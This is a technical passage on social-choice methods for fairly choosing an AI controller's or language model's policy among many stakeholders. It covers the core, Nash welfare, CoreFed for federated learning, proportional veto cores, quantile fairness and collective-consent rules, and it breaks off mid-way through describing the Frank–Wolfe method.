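
The core also rules out very little when policies are random. Suppose a million people's utilities are independent and spread evenly between 1 and 10. The share of people for whom an alternative is at least t times as good as the current policy is then at most about 1/(2t), but a blocking coalition needs a share of at least 1/t. All 1,000 candidates on a random list would therefore almost certainly be in the core. The core is useful when large groups want the same thing and a policy ignores them.

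### One inequality for every coalition

A million people can form about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ coalitions. For a single alternative, we don't need to check them all. We can divide each person's utility from the alternative by their utility from the current policy and sort these ratios. The strongest coalition of k people is the k people with the highest ratios. But if coalitions can propose lotteries, there are infinitely many alternatives to check.

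*Proportional fairness* solves this problem. A policy x is proportionally fair if every available alternative y satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)} \le n.$$

A policy is proportionally fair if no switch to another policy would raise people's utilities on average, with each person's change measured as a percentage of their current utility. The idea comes from controlling data rates in communication networks, according to *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022).

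A policy that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is proportionally fair under two conditions. First, the set of policies must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Second, each person's utility must be positive at the maximum and must be concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies gives the person at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Lotteries over policies meet the convexity and concavity requirements, because a mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery and its utility is exactly that average.

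To prove this, let x maximise Nash welfare, let y be any alternative, and write $r_i = u_i(y)/u_i(x)$. Mix a small amount ε of y into x. By concavity, person i's utility becomes at least $u_i(x)\,[1+\varepsilon(r_i-1)]$. Since x already maximises the sum of logarithms, the mixture can't increase it, and so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+\varepsilon(r_i-1)\bigr)\le 0.$$

Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives $\sum_i (r_i-1)\le 0$, which is the inequality for proportional fairness.

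Suppose a coalition of k people blocks x by proposing y. Each member's ratio must be at least n/k, and at least one must be higher, so the members' ratios add up to more than k × n/k = n. Nobody else's ratio is negative, so the total for all n people is also more than n. This contradicts the inequality, so no coalition can block x.

Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, describe the linear-utility version of this proof as folklore. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) note in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* that the converse also holds for lotteries, so a lottery is proportionally fair exactly when it maximises Nash welfare. Checking the inequality for each single policy is enough, because a lottery's sum of ratios is an average of its policies' sums.

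In the running example, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare picks B with probability 66.8%, C with 29.7% and A with 3.5%. It is worth about (6.8, 6.6, 4.5, 2.9). Five averages prove that it is in the core:

| Alternative | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio to the lottery | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

A controller with $2^{100}$ possible policies has too many to list in such a table. But the sum of ratios is a weighted sum of utilities, in which person i's weight is $1/u_i(x)$, so finding the alternative with the highest sum is an ordinary planning problem with a single reward. If the highest sum is at most n, x is in the core.

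A policy can fail this test and still be in the core. B fails because C's average ratio to B is 1.04, but no coalition blocks B. If no alternative has an average ratio above 1.04, raising everyone's current utility by 4% would leave no coalition able to block the policy. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) proves that coming close to the highest Nash welfare gives approximate proportional fairness and therefore an approximate core, so it isn't necessary to compute the exact maximum.

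### Core-stable federated learning

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the core to *federated learning*, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. The paper treats the model as a shared decision. Each participant's utility is a constant M minus the model's average error, or *loss*, on that participant's data, where M is slightly larger than the worst possible loss.

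Maximising Nash welfare provably gives a model in the core if the utilities are concave, as they are for linear and logistic regression. A core model also provably exists under the weaker conditions that the utilities are continuous and that, for every positively weighted sum of them, the models that maximise it form a convex set.

Their training method, CoreFed, is a small change to the standard method, FedAvg, which averages the participants' updates to the model. CoreFed first divides each update by the participant's current utility, so participants whom the model serves badly have more influence on the next version. The division follows from the objective, because the slope of $\log u$ is $1/u$.

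Ray Chaudhury and colleagues tested CoreFed on the public datasets Adult, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave each participant a different mix of categories, and in one test they added noise to two participants' data. The table shows the utilities of three participants and the sum of the ratios of FedAvg's utilities to CoreFed's.

| Test | FedAvg | CoreFed | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 2.59, 0.77, 1.46 | 2.62, 0.90, 1.53 | 2.8 |
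| MNIST, small neural network | 0.34, 0.29, 0.92 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.91 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small neural network | 0.63, 1.40, 0.51 | 0.73, 1.35, 0.71 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, larger neural network | 0.25, 3.25, 3.46 | 1.63, 3.17, 3.32 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy data | 3.28, 3.30, 1.42 | 3.26, 3.27, 1.95 | 2.7 |

CoreFed raised the lowest utility in every test, and any losses to the other participants were small. With the larger network, the first participant alone would block FedAvg's model, since a third of the 1.63 it gets from CoreFed's model is 0.54, and FedAvg's gives it only 0.25. On Adult, CoreFed's model is better for all three participants. In the other tests, no coalition would block FedAvg's model by proposing CoreFed's.

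All the sums are below 3, as proportional fairness requires, but each compares CoreFed's model with only one alternative. For logistic regression, the theorem covers the other alternatives if training reaches the maximum. Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. For neural networks, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues guarantee only that no coalition has a much better alternative among models with nearly the same parameters as CoreFed's. The experiments had at most ten participants.

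Later work on federated learning uses coalitions differently. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, divide payments among participants to minimise the greatest dissatisfaction of any subgroup. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) lets compatible participants form groups that each train their own model. This is often better than a compromise, but people who share an electricity grid can't split up this way.

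### When the core is empty

The proof relies on mixtures, and without them the core can be empty. If we rule out mixtures in the 60/40 example, choosing L gives the minority 0, so the minority blocks L by proposing R. The majority blocks R in the same way, by proposing L. Letting policies fall short of the core by some percentage doesn't help, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

Fain and colleagues therefore allow a fixed shortfall. They study decisions that choose exactly one option on each of many separate issues. A person's utilities add up across issues, and we scale them so that the option the person values most across all issues is worth 1. There is then always an outcome that no coalition would block if everyone's utility were 2 higher. No general guarantee can reduce this shortfall below 1. A shortfall of 2 is small for someone who cares about 500 issues, but it makes the guarantee worthless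 for someone who cares about only one.

Maximising Nash welfare without lotteries doesn't achieve this. In Fain and colleagues' example, with 100 issues and 200 people, each of the first 100 people cares only about getting the first option on one particular issue. The other 100 people value the second option on every issue at 1 and the first at 0.01. Maximising Nash welfare means choosing the first option every time, because any other outcome leaves someone with 0. Everyone then gets a utility of 1. But the other 100 people could have had 100 each if the second option were chosen every time, and because they are half the population, they can claim half of that, or 50 each.

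Adding 1 to everyone's utility before multiplying fixes this, because one person's zero no longer makes the whole product zero. The outcome that maximises this adjusted product is always within 2 of the core. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but Fain and colleagues give a fast local search with almost the same guarantee.

If a controller can randomise its actions, the core always contains a policy, because the proof applies to the controller's occupancy measures. This guarantee concerns expected utility, but a grid controller wouldn't have to rely on a single draw. It could use L on 60% of days and R on the rest.

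### The choice of zero

Doubling one person's utilities doubles both what they have and what they could claim, so the core stays the same, but adding a constant changes it. If we add 1 to every utility in the running example, D is worth 9 to the 30% group, which can then claim 4.5. A is now worth 5 to that group, so the coalition no longer blocks A. If the constant is large enough, every efficient policy is in the core, because no alternative is more than slightly better in percentage terms.

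In federated learning, when a participant's utility is defined as a constant M minus their loss, the choice of M can determine whether a coalition blocks a model. Suppose two of three participants each have a loss of 1 under the proposed model and 0.1 under an alternative. If M is 2, the proposed model gives each of them a utility of 1. The alternative gives each 1.9, which is multiplied by the coalition's two-thirds share of participants to get about 1.27, so they block the proposed model. If M is 4, the proposed model gives each of them 3, and the alternative gives only 2.6 after the same scaling, so they don't block it.

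Cookson and colleagues show that using costs instead of utilities can have perverse results. Suppose option 1 costs nine people 1 each and a tenth person nothing, while option 2 costs only the tenth person 1. The natural counterpart of proportional fairness for costs reverses the inequality. Among lotteries in which everyone bears some expected cost, only the one that picks option 1 with probability 90% satisfies this reversed condition. With 99 people against one, the probability rises to 99%, so a larger group is more likely to get the option that hurts it.

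One proposal is to measure each person's gain over their own worst option and then maximise Nash welfare. The result is always in the *completion core*, a version of the core in which a coalition with share s controls that share of the probability and assumes that its members get their worst options with the remaining probability.

This can change which policies are in the core. In the running example, the four groups value their worst options at 3, 3, 2 and 1. The 50% group gains 7 from A and 3 from C, so it blocks C by claiming 3.5. Only B remains in the core if we exclude lotteries. If we add the random power-cutter from earlier, which is worth (1, 1, 1, 0.5), the 50% group gains 9 from A and 5 from C. It can then claim only 4.5, so C returns to the core. An option nobody wants can therefore change the result, as it can when we rescale utilities to run from 0 to 1. Basing the disagreement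 point on what would really happen without an agreement avoids this.

### Whether influence should follow numbers

Even if everyone agrees on where zero utility lies, someone may object that a group's size is a poor measure of what it deserves. People who depend on ventilators may be 0.1% of a power grid's users, and the core guarantees them only 0.1% of their best utility if nobody else joins their coalition.

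One response is to weight people differently. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues define a weighted core, in which s is the coalition's share of the total weight, and prove that maximising the weighted sum of logarithms gives a policy in it. In the running example, the 5% group can block B on its own if each of its members counts as seven people. Its share is then 27%, so it can claim about 2.2 by proposing E, which is more than the 2 it gets under B. C stays in the core under these weights.

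A coalition could instead claim a share of the resources. If a city has a budget to spend, for example, a coalition of 20% of the stakeholders could propose any way of spending 20% of the budget and count the full utility of the result. Fain and colleagues point out that such a share is hard to define when there is nothing to divide, as would often be the case with a chatbot's rules about refusing requests.

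In a committee election, the seats can be divided among groups of voters. Voters approve as many candidates as they like and prefer committees with more candidates they approve of. A coalition of voters blocks a committee if its share of the seats, in proportion to its size, is enough to elect a smaller committee that everyone in the coalition prefers. Choosing ten principles for a chatbot from a longer list is a similar problem.

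*Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) uses an example with three voters and three seats to show that maximising Nash welfare can produce an outcome outside this version of the core. Candidates can hold fractions of a seat, but at most one full seat each. Two voters approve of the same candidate, and each also approves of a separate one. The third voter approves of two others. Maximising Nash welfare gives one seat to the shared candidate, one to a candidate the third voter approves of, and a third of a seat to each of the other three. The first two voters each get 1.33 seats' worth of candidates they approve of. With their two-thirds of the seats, they could elect the shared candidate and half of each separate one, giving them 1.5 each.

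According to *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), it was an open question for almost ten years whether such a core always exists when candidates can't hold fractions of a seat. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, by Becker, Greger and Peters, proved in September 2026 that it does, even without lotteries. As with proportional fairness, a certificate replaces the search through coalitions. It consists of payments from voters to candidates, which show that no losing candidate has too much support. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a committee with such a certificate. This matters because checking whether an arbitrary committee is in the core is coNP-hard, as Goel and colleagues note, so there is probably no fast general method. The existence result depends on approval ballots, since the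 core can be empty if voters value some candidates more than others.

### Sharing decisions instead of utility

Caiata, Blair and Larson argue in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) that people care about having an equal say as well as the results. They study a system that repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives every person some reward. A person's *decision share* is the total probability that the system chooses one of that person's favourite options. The *procedural core* is defined like the ordinary core, but with decision shares instead of utilities.

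The two cores can conflict. In an example from Caiata and colleagues, the first option is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and the second is worth 0.99 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Nash welfare always picks the second. Ann loses almost nothing, but her favourite never wins, so her decision share is 0. In the procedural core she can claim a share of one half, so she blocks the policy. Giving her that share would halve Ben's utility. Many people would consider her claim a poor reason to do that, but Caiata and colleagues defend losses like Ben's as necessary for equal representation.

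They prove that maximising the product of decision shares gives a policy in the procedural core, by essentially the same argument as for utilities. They also prove that every policy in the procedural core is *procedurally fair*, meaning that we can split its probabilities into equal parts, one for each person, with each part going only to that person's favourites.

Caiata and colleagues measured how much total utility is lost by choosing procedurally fair policies, using 7,776 artificial problems with two to ten people and two to ten options. These policies achieved 97% of the highest possible total utility on average. Policies that maximised ordinary Nash welfare achieved almost 100%, but scored only 0.82 out of 1 for procedural fairness. In a test with 50 voters' real rankings of four candidates, the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the highest possible total utility. Caiata and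 colleagues had to invent the utilities in that test, giving each voter's first choice 0.9 and last choice 0.1.

The loss can be more serious for a small group. In the running example, maximising the product of decision shares picks A with probability 50%, D with about 43% and E with about 7%. It never picks B or C, because neither is anyone's favourite. This lottery gives the four groups utilities of about (6.9, 5.6, 5.0, 2.4). Although procedurally fair, it is not Pareto-optimal, because a lottery that picks A with probability 3/14, B with 1/14 and C with 10/14 gives the three larger groups exactly the same utilities and raises the 5% group from 2.4 to 3.9.

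In return, the procedural core needs much less information. It uses only people's favourite policies, so it doesn't depend on a zero point or on how strongly people feel. It therefore also ignores which policies people would accept as a second choice and which they would most like to prevent.

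## Sharing out vetoes when utilities cannot be compared

Each person's full ranking of the policies shows which ones they most want to prevent as well as which they like best, and rankings can be used without comparing people's utilities. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed using rankings to share out vetoes, so that a group with x% of the people may veto x% of the policies.

### The proportional veto core

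Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, state the rule precisely. With n people and m policies, a coalition of k people can veto

$$v(k) = \left\lceil \frac{mk}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

policies, the largest whole number strictly below its proportional share. It blocks a policy if the share of policies that all its members prefer to that one is more than 1 − k/n, because its vetoes are then enough to strike out all the others. The *proportional veto core* contains the policies that no coalition blocks.

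In the running example, the groups have these rankings and vetoes:

| Group | Ranking, best to worst | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A, B, C, D, E | 2 |
| 30% | D, B, C, A, E | 1 |
| 15% | D and E tied, C, B, A | 0 |
| 5% | E, C, D, B, A | 0 |

The 50% group prefers A, B and C to both D and E. Those three are 60% of the policies, and the group needs more than 50% to block a policy, so it blocks D and E. The 30% and 15% groups can pool their shares of 1.5 and 0.75 policies, which gives them two vetoes. Both groups prefer B, C and D to A. Those three are also 60% of the policies, and together the groups need more than 55%, so they block A.

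Nobody blocks B or C, though C is only narrowly safe. The two larger groups, 80% of the people, prefer B to C, but B is exactly 20% of the policies and they would need more than 20% to block C. The core with comparable gains also kept B and C, but here only the order of each group's utilities matters, so the result would be the same if the 5% group valued E at 800 instead of 8.

The whole population has m − 1 vetoes, so it blocks any policy that is worse for everyone than some other policy. Every policy in the core is therefore Pareto-optimal if nobody is indifferent between any two policies. Moulin proved that the core is never empty. He also proved that no rule can leave a smaller core if it gives coalitions of the same size the same number of vetoes and always leaves at least one policy.

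A minority can block the majority's favourite. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 people rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can block a because they prefer two-thirds of the options to it, which is more than the 60% they need. Everyone prefers b to c, so c is blocked too and only b remains.

How much the veto core narrows the choice depends on how much people's dislikes overlap. In the running example, it eliminates three of the five policies, while efficiency eliminates none. Ianovski and Kondratev prove that if a very large population ranks the policies at random, about half remain in the core on average. Those that remain are almost certainly the policies that fewer than n/m people rank last. Since each policy gets about n/m last places, which half remains is a matter of chance. Efficiency would eliminate almost none of the policies in this case.

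### Finding a policy in the core

*Veto by consumption* is one way to pick a single policy. Each policy starts as one unit, and everyone uses up their least favourite remaining policy at the same speed until only one policy is left, which wins.

In the running example, the two larger groups start by using up E and the two smaller ones start by using up A. When E is gone, the 30% group joins the smaller groups on A, while the 50% group moves to D. Once A and D are gone, 80% of the people are using up C and 20% are using up B, so C runs out first and B wins.

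*Computing the proportional veto core* proves that the winner is always in the core. Suppose a coalition with a share s of the people blocked the winner. Its members would all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the policies to the winner, leaving less than a share s, including the winner itself. The winner lasts until the end of the run, so the members use up only policies from this smaller set. But they use up exactly a share s of all policies over the run, which is a contradiction.

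People could also take turns casting vetoes, but the order of turns affects the result. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), a policy is in the core exactly when such a procedure can select it.

We can check whether a policy is in the core without trying every coalition, by calculating the maximum flow through a network that links people to policies. Ianovski and Kondratev's method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of people, which is too slow for a million separate rankings. But people with the same ranking can share a node, and five policies have only 120 possible rankings without ties.

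Ianovski and Kondratev show that someone who judges the core by its worst policy can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, but someone who judges it by its best policy never can.

Common voting rules can pick policies well outside the core. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, had a language model play 100 people and rank 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each voting rule used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. Its choice was scored by how much harder blocking would have to be made, as a share of all statements, to stop every coalition from blocking that choice. On abortion, the average was 0.1% for veto by consumption, 1.1% for the Schulze method (which follows majority preferences) and 8.7% for plurality voting. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, which averaged 6.1%.

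### Measuring policies by volume

A controller that can randomise has infinitely many policies, so we can't count them. Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes instead. Each policy corresponds to a point in the polytope of achievable occupancy measures, and the share of policies in a set is the fraction of the polytope's volume that the set occupies. This share is also the probability that a point drawn uniformly at random from the polytope falls in the set.

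A coalition with a share s of the people then blocks a policy if its members all prefer every policy in some set to that policy, and the set has a volume share of at least 1 − s + ε, where ε is a small tolerance below 1/n. Chooi and colleagues show that, without a tolerance, a core over infinitely many options can be empty. Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policies that person prefers, so it doesn't change the core.

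To find a policy in this core, Alamdari and colleagues adapt an algorithm from federated learning:

1. Start with the whole polytope, and set each person's veto share slightly below 1/n so that something is left at the end.
2. Take the first person and search for the utility level below which the remaining policies make up that share of the original volume. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible levels.
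3. Remove every policy below that level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other people.
5. From what remains, choose the policy with the highest total utility.

Suppose the earlier example has ten people, six who want L and four who want R. The policies form a line from "never L" to "always L". Each of the six vetoes about a tenth of the line from the "never L" end, and each of the four vetoes about a tenth from the other end. The remaining policies choose L close to 60% of the time, the same compromise that maximises Nash welfare.

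The final policy is Pareto-optimal because any policy that dominated it would also meet every person's minimum and have a higher total utility. This last step adds up utilities, which Alamdari and colleagues rescale to run from 0 to 1 for each person, so the choice of scale again affects which of the unvetoed policies is chosen.

### A guarantee for every individual

Each person's veto share shrinks as the population grows, but a guarantee based on *quantile fairness* does not. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone finds it at least as good as a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a q-quantile fair policy with q of at least 1/e (about 37%) always exists, however many people there are.

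The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Each person's utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so the policies a person likes no better than the centroid all lie on one side of a flat cut through it. Branko Grünbaum proved that each side of such a cut contains at least 1/e of the polytope's volume.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose a system has one state and ℓ actions, and each of ℓ people objects to a different action. Any policy must give some action a probability of at least 1/ℓ. For the person who objects to that action, at most $(1-1/\ell)^{\ell-1}$ of all policies by volume are no better than the chosen one, and this bound approaches 1/e (about 37%) as ℓ grows. If each person instead wanted a different action, giving every action equal probability would be at least as good for everyone as about 63% of policies when ℓ is large.

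The centroid ignores people's preferences, so a much better policy may exist. To find one, the *max-quantile* algorithm searches for the highest possible q. For each q it tries, it works out the utility each person needs and uses a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone that much. It then picks the policy with the highest total utility among those that reach the highest q.

In a large population, the best q may not be much higher than the guarantee. If two people have exactly opposite preferences and one prefers a policy to 60% of all policies, the other prefers it to only 40%. A single such pair therefore keeps q at or below 50%.

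### Voting over volumes

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt voting rules to the polytope, but some of these rules are very hard to compute. Plurality voting chooses the policy that is optimal for the most people. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the highest possible number of supporters, where $n$ is the number of people. For a million people, that fraction is one-thousandth.

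The proof turns a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them, into a choice of policy. Each point becomes a person, and each link becomes a state with two actions, one for the person at each end. Each person wants their own action in every state that involves them. A policy can be ideal for two people only if no link joins them, so finding the plurality winner means finding the largest set of unlinked points.

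In approval voting, each person approves a policy if they find it at least as good as a share α of all policies. If α is at most 1/e, there is a policy that everyone approves, and we can find it easily if we can measure volumes. If α is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. Alamdari and colleagues don't settle the cases in between.

Under the *Borda rule*, each person scores a policy by the share of policies they find no better than it, and the policy with the highest total score wins. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the winner is NP-hard, but the question is open. A q-quantile fair policy achieves at least a share q of the highest Borda score, and such a policy always exists for q of about 37%.

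Mixed-integer programming solvers can handle small cases in practice. Approval voting needs one yes-or-no variable per person, and an approximate version of Borda needs several.

### The warehouse experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested several of these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. In one setting, five people each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people each care about a random subset. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor, then compared the resulting policies on utilities rescaled from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over ten random instances. A lower Gini coefficient means more equal utilities.

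| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Max-quantile gave the most equal results, and Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare with ten people. Maximising the total almost ignored one of the five people. However, the comparison favours the volume-based rules, because the first two rules used the unscaled penalties and the scoring removed the scale. If a large penalty means someone has more at stake, removing the scale discards information that should count.

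The experiments didn't include the proportional veto core. Each rule took less than ten minutes to run, but estimating how people rate policies from a sample of 500,000 random policies took up to two hours per instance on 20 parallel processes.

### Deciding which policies are acceptable

A ranking shows which policy someone likes least but not whether that person would accept it. The collective-consent methods of Dong and colleagues, which return a set of policies, therefore also use each person's threshold for acceptance. The paper turns its three grounds for excluding a policy into precise principles:

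- *Sufficient support:* at least a fixed share of people must accept the policy.
- *Minority protection:* a group with a shared strong objection can exclude some policies, whatever everyone else reports.
- *Decisively better alternatives:* if everyone accepts some policy, any policy that someone rejects is out.

The ordinary veto core can violate the first principle badly. Suppose four people rank five policies. Each person ranks a different policy last, all four rank the fifth policy second to last, and each accepts only their top three. Each person vetoes their own last choice, so only the fifth policy remains. Nobody accepts it, although each of the other four is acceptable to three people.

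The *Disapproval Veto Core* changes the ordinary veto core so that people can't join in blocking a policy they accept. It protects minorities in proportion to their size but still keeps the fifth policy in this example.

The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* gives objectors more power against less popular policies. A coalition S that unanimously rejects policy c blocks it if

$$\frac{|S|}{\text{number of people who accept } c} > 1 - \mu,$$

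where μ is the share of policies that everyone in S prefers to c. It also excludes any policy that nobody accepts, so in the four-person example it returns an empty set.

In the running example, suppose everyone accepts policies worth at least 4 to them.

| Policy | Share who accept it | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Kept | Excluded |
| B | 95% | Kept | Kept |
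| C | 100% | Kept | Kept |
| D | 95% | Kept | Kept |
| E | 20% | Excluded | Excluded |

A survives in the Disapproval Veto Core because the 30% group now accepts it and so can't join other groups in blocking it. The two smallest groups, 20% of the people, prefer all four other policies to A. Those four are exactly 80% of the policies, but the groups must prefer more than 80% to A to block it. In the approval-weighted version, the groups' weight is 20/80, or 25%, which lowers the threshold to more than 75%, so they can block A.

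Under the approval-weighted rule, a group with a share s of the people can always exclude a share s/(1 − s) of the policies. That is 5.3% for a group of 5%, 25% for a group of 20%, and 100% for a group of 50%. Every policy that remains therefore has the support of at least half the people. Doubling everyone's veto power would also achieve this, but it would double the power of even the smallest groups.

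For the third principle, Dong and colleagues use the *disapproval Smith set*, which compares policies in pairs. In each pair, a person supports a policy they accept over one they reject. If they reject both, they support the one they prefer. The set keeps each policy that can reach every other through a chain of wins or ties. If there is at least one policy that everyone accepts, the set keeps exactly the policies that everyone accepts. Applying it after the approval-weighted rule leaves only C in the example.

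They tested the methods on five datasets:

- CoVal has 319 decisions in which people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable.
- A political dataset has nine election surveys.
- A kidney dataset has 60 decisions about which of 100 hypothetical patients could receive a transplant, based on 301 people's priorities.
- A dataset derived from the Moral Machine, an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, has 60 decisions with 137 people and 100 policies.
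- A synthetic dataset has 600 computer-generated decisions with 50 voters and five options.

The table shows how often two of the methods failed on the first four.

| Dataset | Decisions | Disapproval Veto Core kept an option that fewer than half accept | Majority threshold kept an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
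| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The majority threshold, which keeps every option that at least half accept, also failed minorities in 115 of the 600 synthetic decisions. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had neither kind of failure on any dataset, as the theory guarantees. But in at least 132 of the 175 CoVal decisions that included an option everyone accepted, the core also kept options that someone rejected. Adding the disapproval Smith set prevents this.

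The kidney and Moral Machine results depend on assumptions about what people would accept. For the kidney data, Dong and colleagues counted a patient as acceptable to someone if that person's estimated utility for the patient was positive. For the Moral Machine data, they generated acceptances by formula. CoVal and the political surveys are better evidence because participants reported what they would accept.

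### What counts as a share of all policies

Every veto share is a share of a list or volume of policies, so whoever defines the available policies influences the result. If we add the random power-cutter from earlier to the running example, everyone ranks it last, but A and D return to the ordinary veto core. This happens because the coalitions that blocked A and D now prefer only half of the policies to them, which is no longer enough to block them.

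On a finite list, we can avoid this by removing dominated policies first. That may be impossible in the occupancy polytope. If some change in behaviour would benefit everyone, every point in the polytope's interior is dominated, so removing the dominated points would remove all the volume.

Removing dominated policies doesn't help with duplicates. Suppose we add two policies to the original five, and everyone values both the same as A. The 50% group now prefers four of the seven policies to C and blocks it. The other groups can no longer block A, because B, C and D make up only three-sevenths of the list. Someone who favours A could therefore eliminate C by proposing minor variations of A.

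The same thing happens with volumes. In the example of L and R, suppose the controller has two ways to carry out R, with identical effects on everyone. The policies now form a triangle instead of a line, and more of its area is close to R. The veto core then chooses L about 37% of the time, down from 60%. With ten ways to carry out R, it chooses L about 9% of the time.

Chooi and colleagues argue that counting similar options separately can be useful. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements that people consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. A voting rule that ignores duplicates chooses the insult if a slight majority prefers it. The veto core lets the minority block it, because the insult is only one of the 100 statements.

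They therefore recommend choosing a probability distribution over options that people broadly accept, and using it to measure shares. One way is to pick a random person and generate a statement from that person's point of view. But this can strengthen the majority. If the 60% of people who want L propose L and the others propose R, L has 60% of the weight. The majority can then block everything except L, and the minority can't block L.

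Even with a fair distribution, a share of volume can be a poor guide to utility. Suppose a controller chooses between two actions in each of 100 equally common situations, and one stakeholder always wants the first. That stakeholder's utility is the average probability of the first action. Across policies drawn evenly from the polytope, this utility has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The 37% guarantee therefore ensures a utility of about 0.49. A policy that the stakeholder prefers to 99% of all policies gives a utility of only about 0.57, although the best possible policy gives 1.

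For the same reason, a tiny veto share can be worth more than it seems. In this example, one person in a million can block any policy that gives them a utility below about 0.36, whereas on the line between L and R they can block only policies within a millionth of their worst outcome.

When the list of policies is finite, one person among a million usually has no veto. If there are 1,000 policies, a group from that million needs more than 1,000 people to veto one. Rounding can also change the result a lot. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev with four people and five policies, each person has one veto and only one policy survives. Adding a fifth person reduces each person's share to exactly one policy, which is not enough for a veto, and four policies survive.

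Large populations also make it harder to measure volumes accurately. Randomised methods can approximate a polytope's volume in polynomial time, but with a million people the sequential algorithm must measure slices of about one-millionth of the total. A sample of 500,000 policies, as in the warehouse experiments, would contain on average half a policy from each person's slice. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms.

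## Computing one policy directly

Policy volumes are hard to measure with a million stakeholders, but we can find one efficient policy by maximizing a formula such as Nash welfare, without computing volumes or the frontier. If a formula's score increases with each stakeholder's utility, the policy with the highest score is efficient, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. The plain average and Nash welfare both have this property, and the lottery that maximizes Nash welfare is also in the core.

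### The Nash problem as one program

The earlier controller with $2^{100}$ policies has an occupancy measure of only 200 numbers, one for each combination of its 100 states and two actions. Hall and colleagues show how to optimise these numbers directly for runs of a fixed length. For runs without an end, the problem is

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)-b_i\Bigr)$$

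subject to the following condition for every state s:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Here $b_i$ is what stakeholder i gets without an agreement, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, P gives the probabilities of moving between states, and γ is the factor that discounts each later step. Under the condition, the expected visits to a state must equal the expected starts there plus the expected arrivals.

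Each term is the logarithm of a linear function, so the objective is concave and every local maximum is a global one. Under the resulting policy, the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. If we maximise the average or the minimum instead, the problem becomes a linear program.

The same idea works for text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) finds the lottery over complete statements that has the highest Nash welfare, then uses it to calculate the probability of each next word or word fragment. A language model that samples using these probabilities produces statements from that lottery.

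An ordinary reward function can't always replace this program. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves that, for some concave objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. Our earlier example with options L and R shows why. The best lottery picks L 60% of the time, but any weighted sum of the two groups' utilities is highest for L alone, highest for R alone, or the same for every lottery. The search therefore has to change the weights as it runs and keep a mixture of policies.

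### Solving it with ordinary reinforcement learning

The *Frank–Wolfe method*, published in 1956, replaces the concave problem with a series of single-objective problems. For Nash welfare, it works as follows:

1. Start with any policy that gives everyone more than they would get without an agreement.
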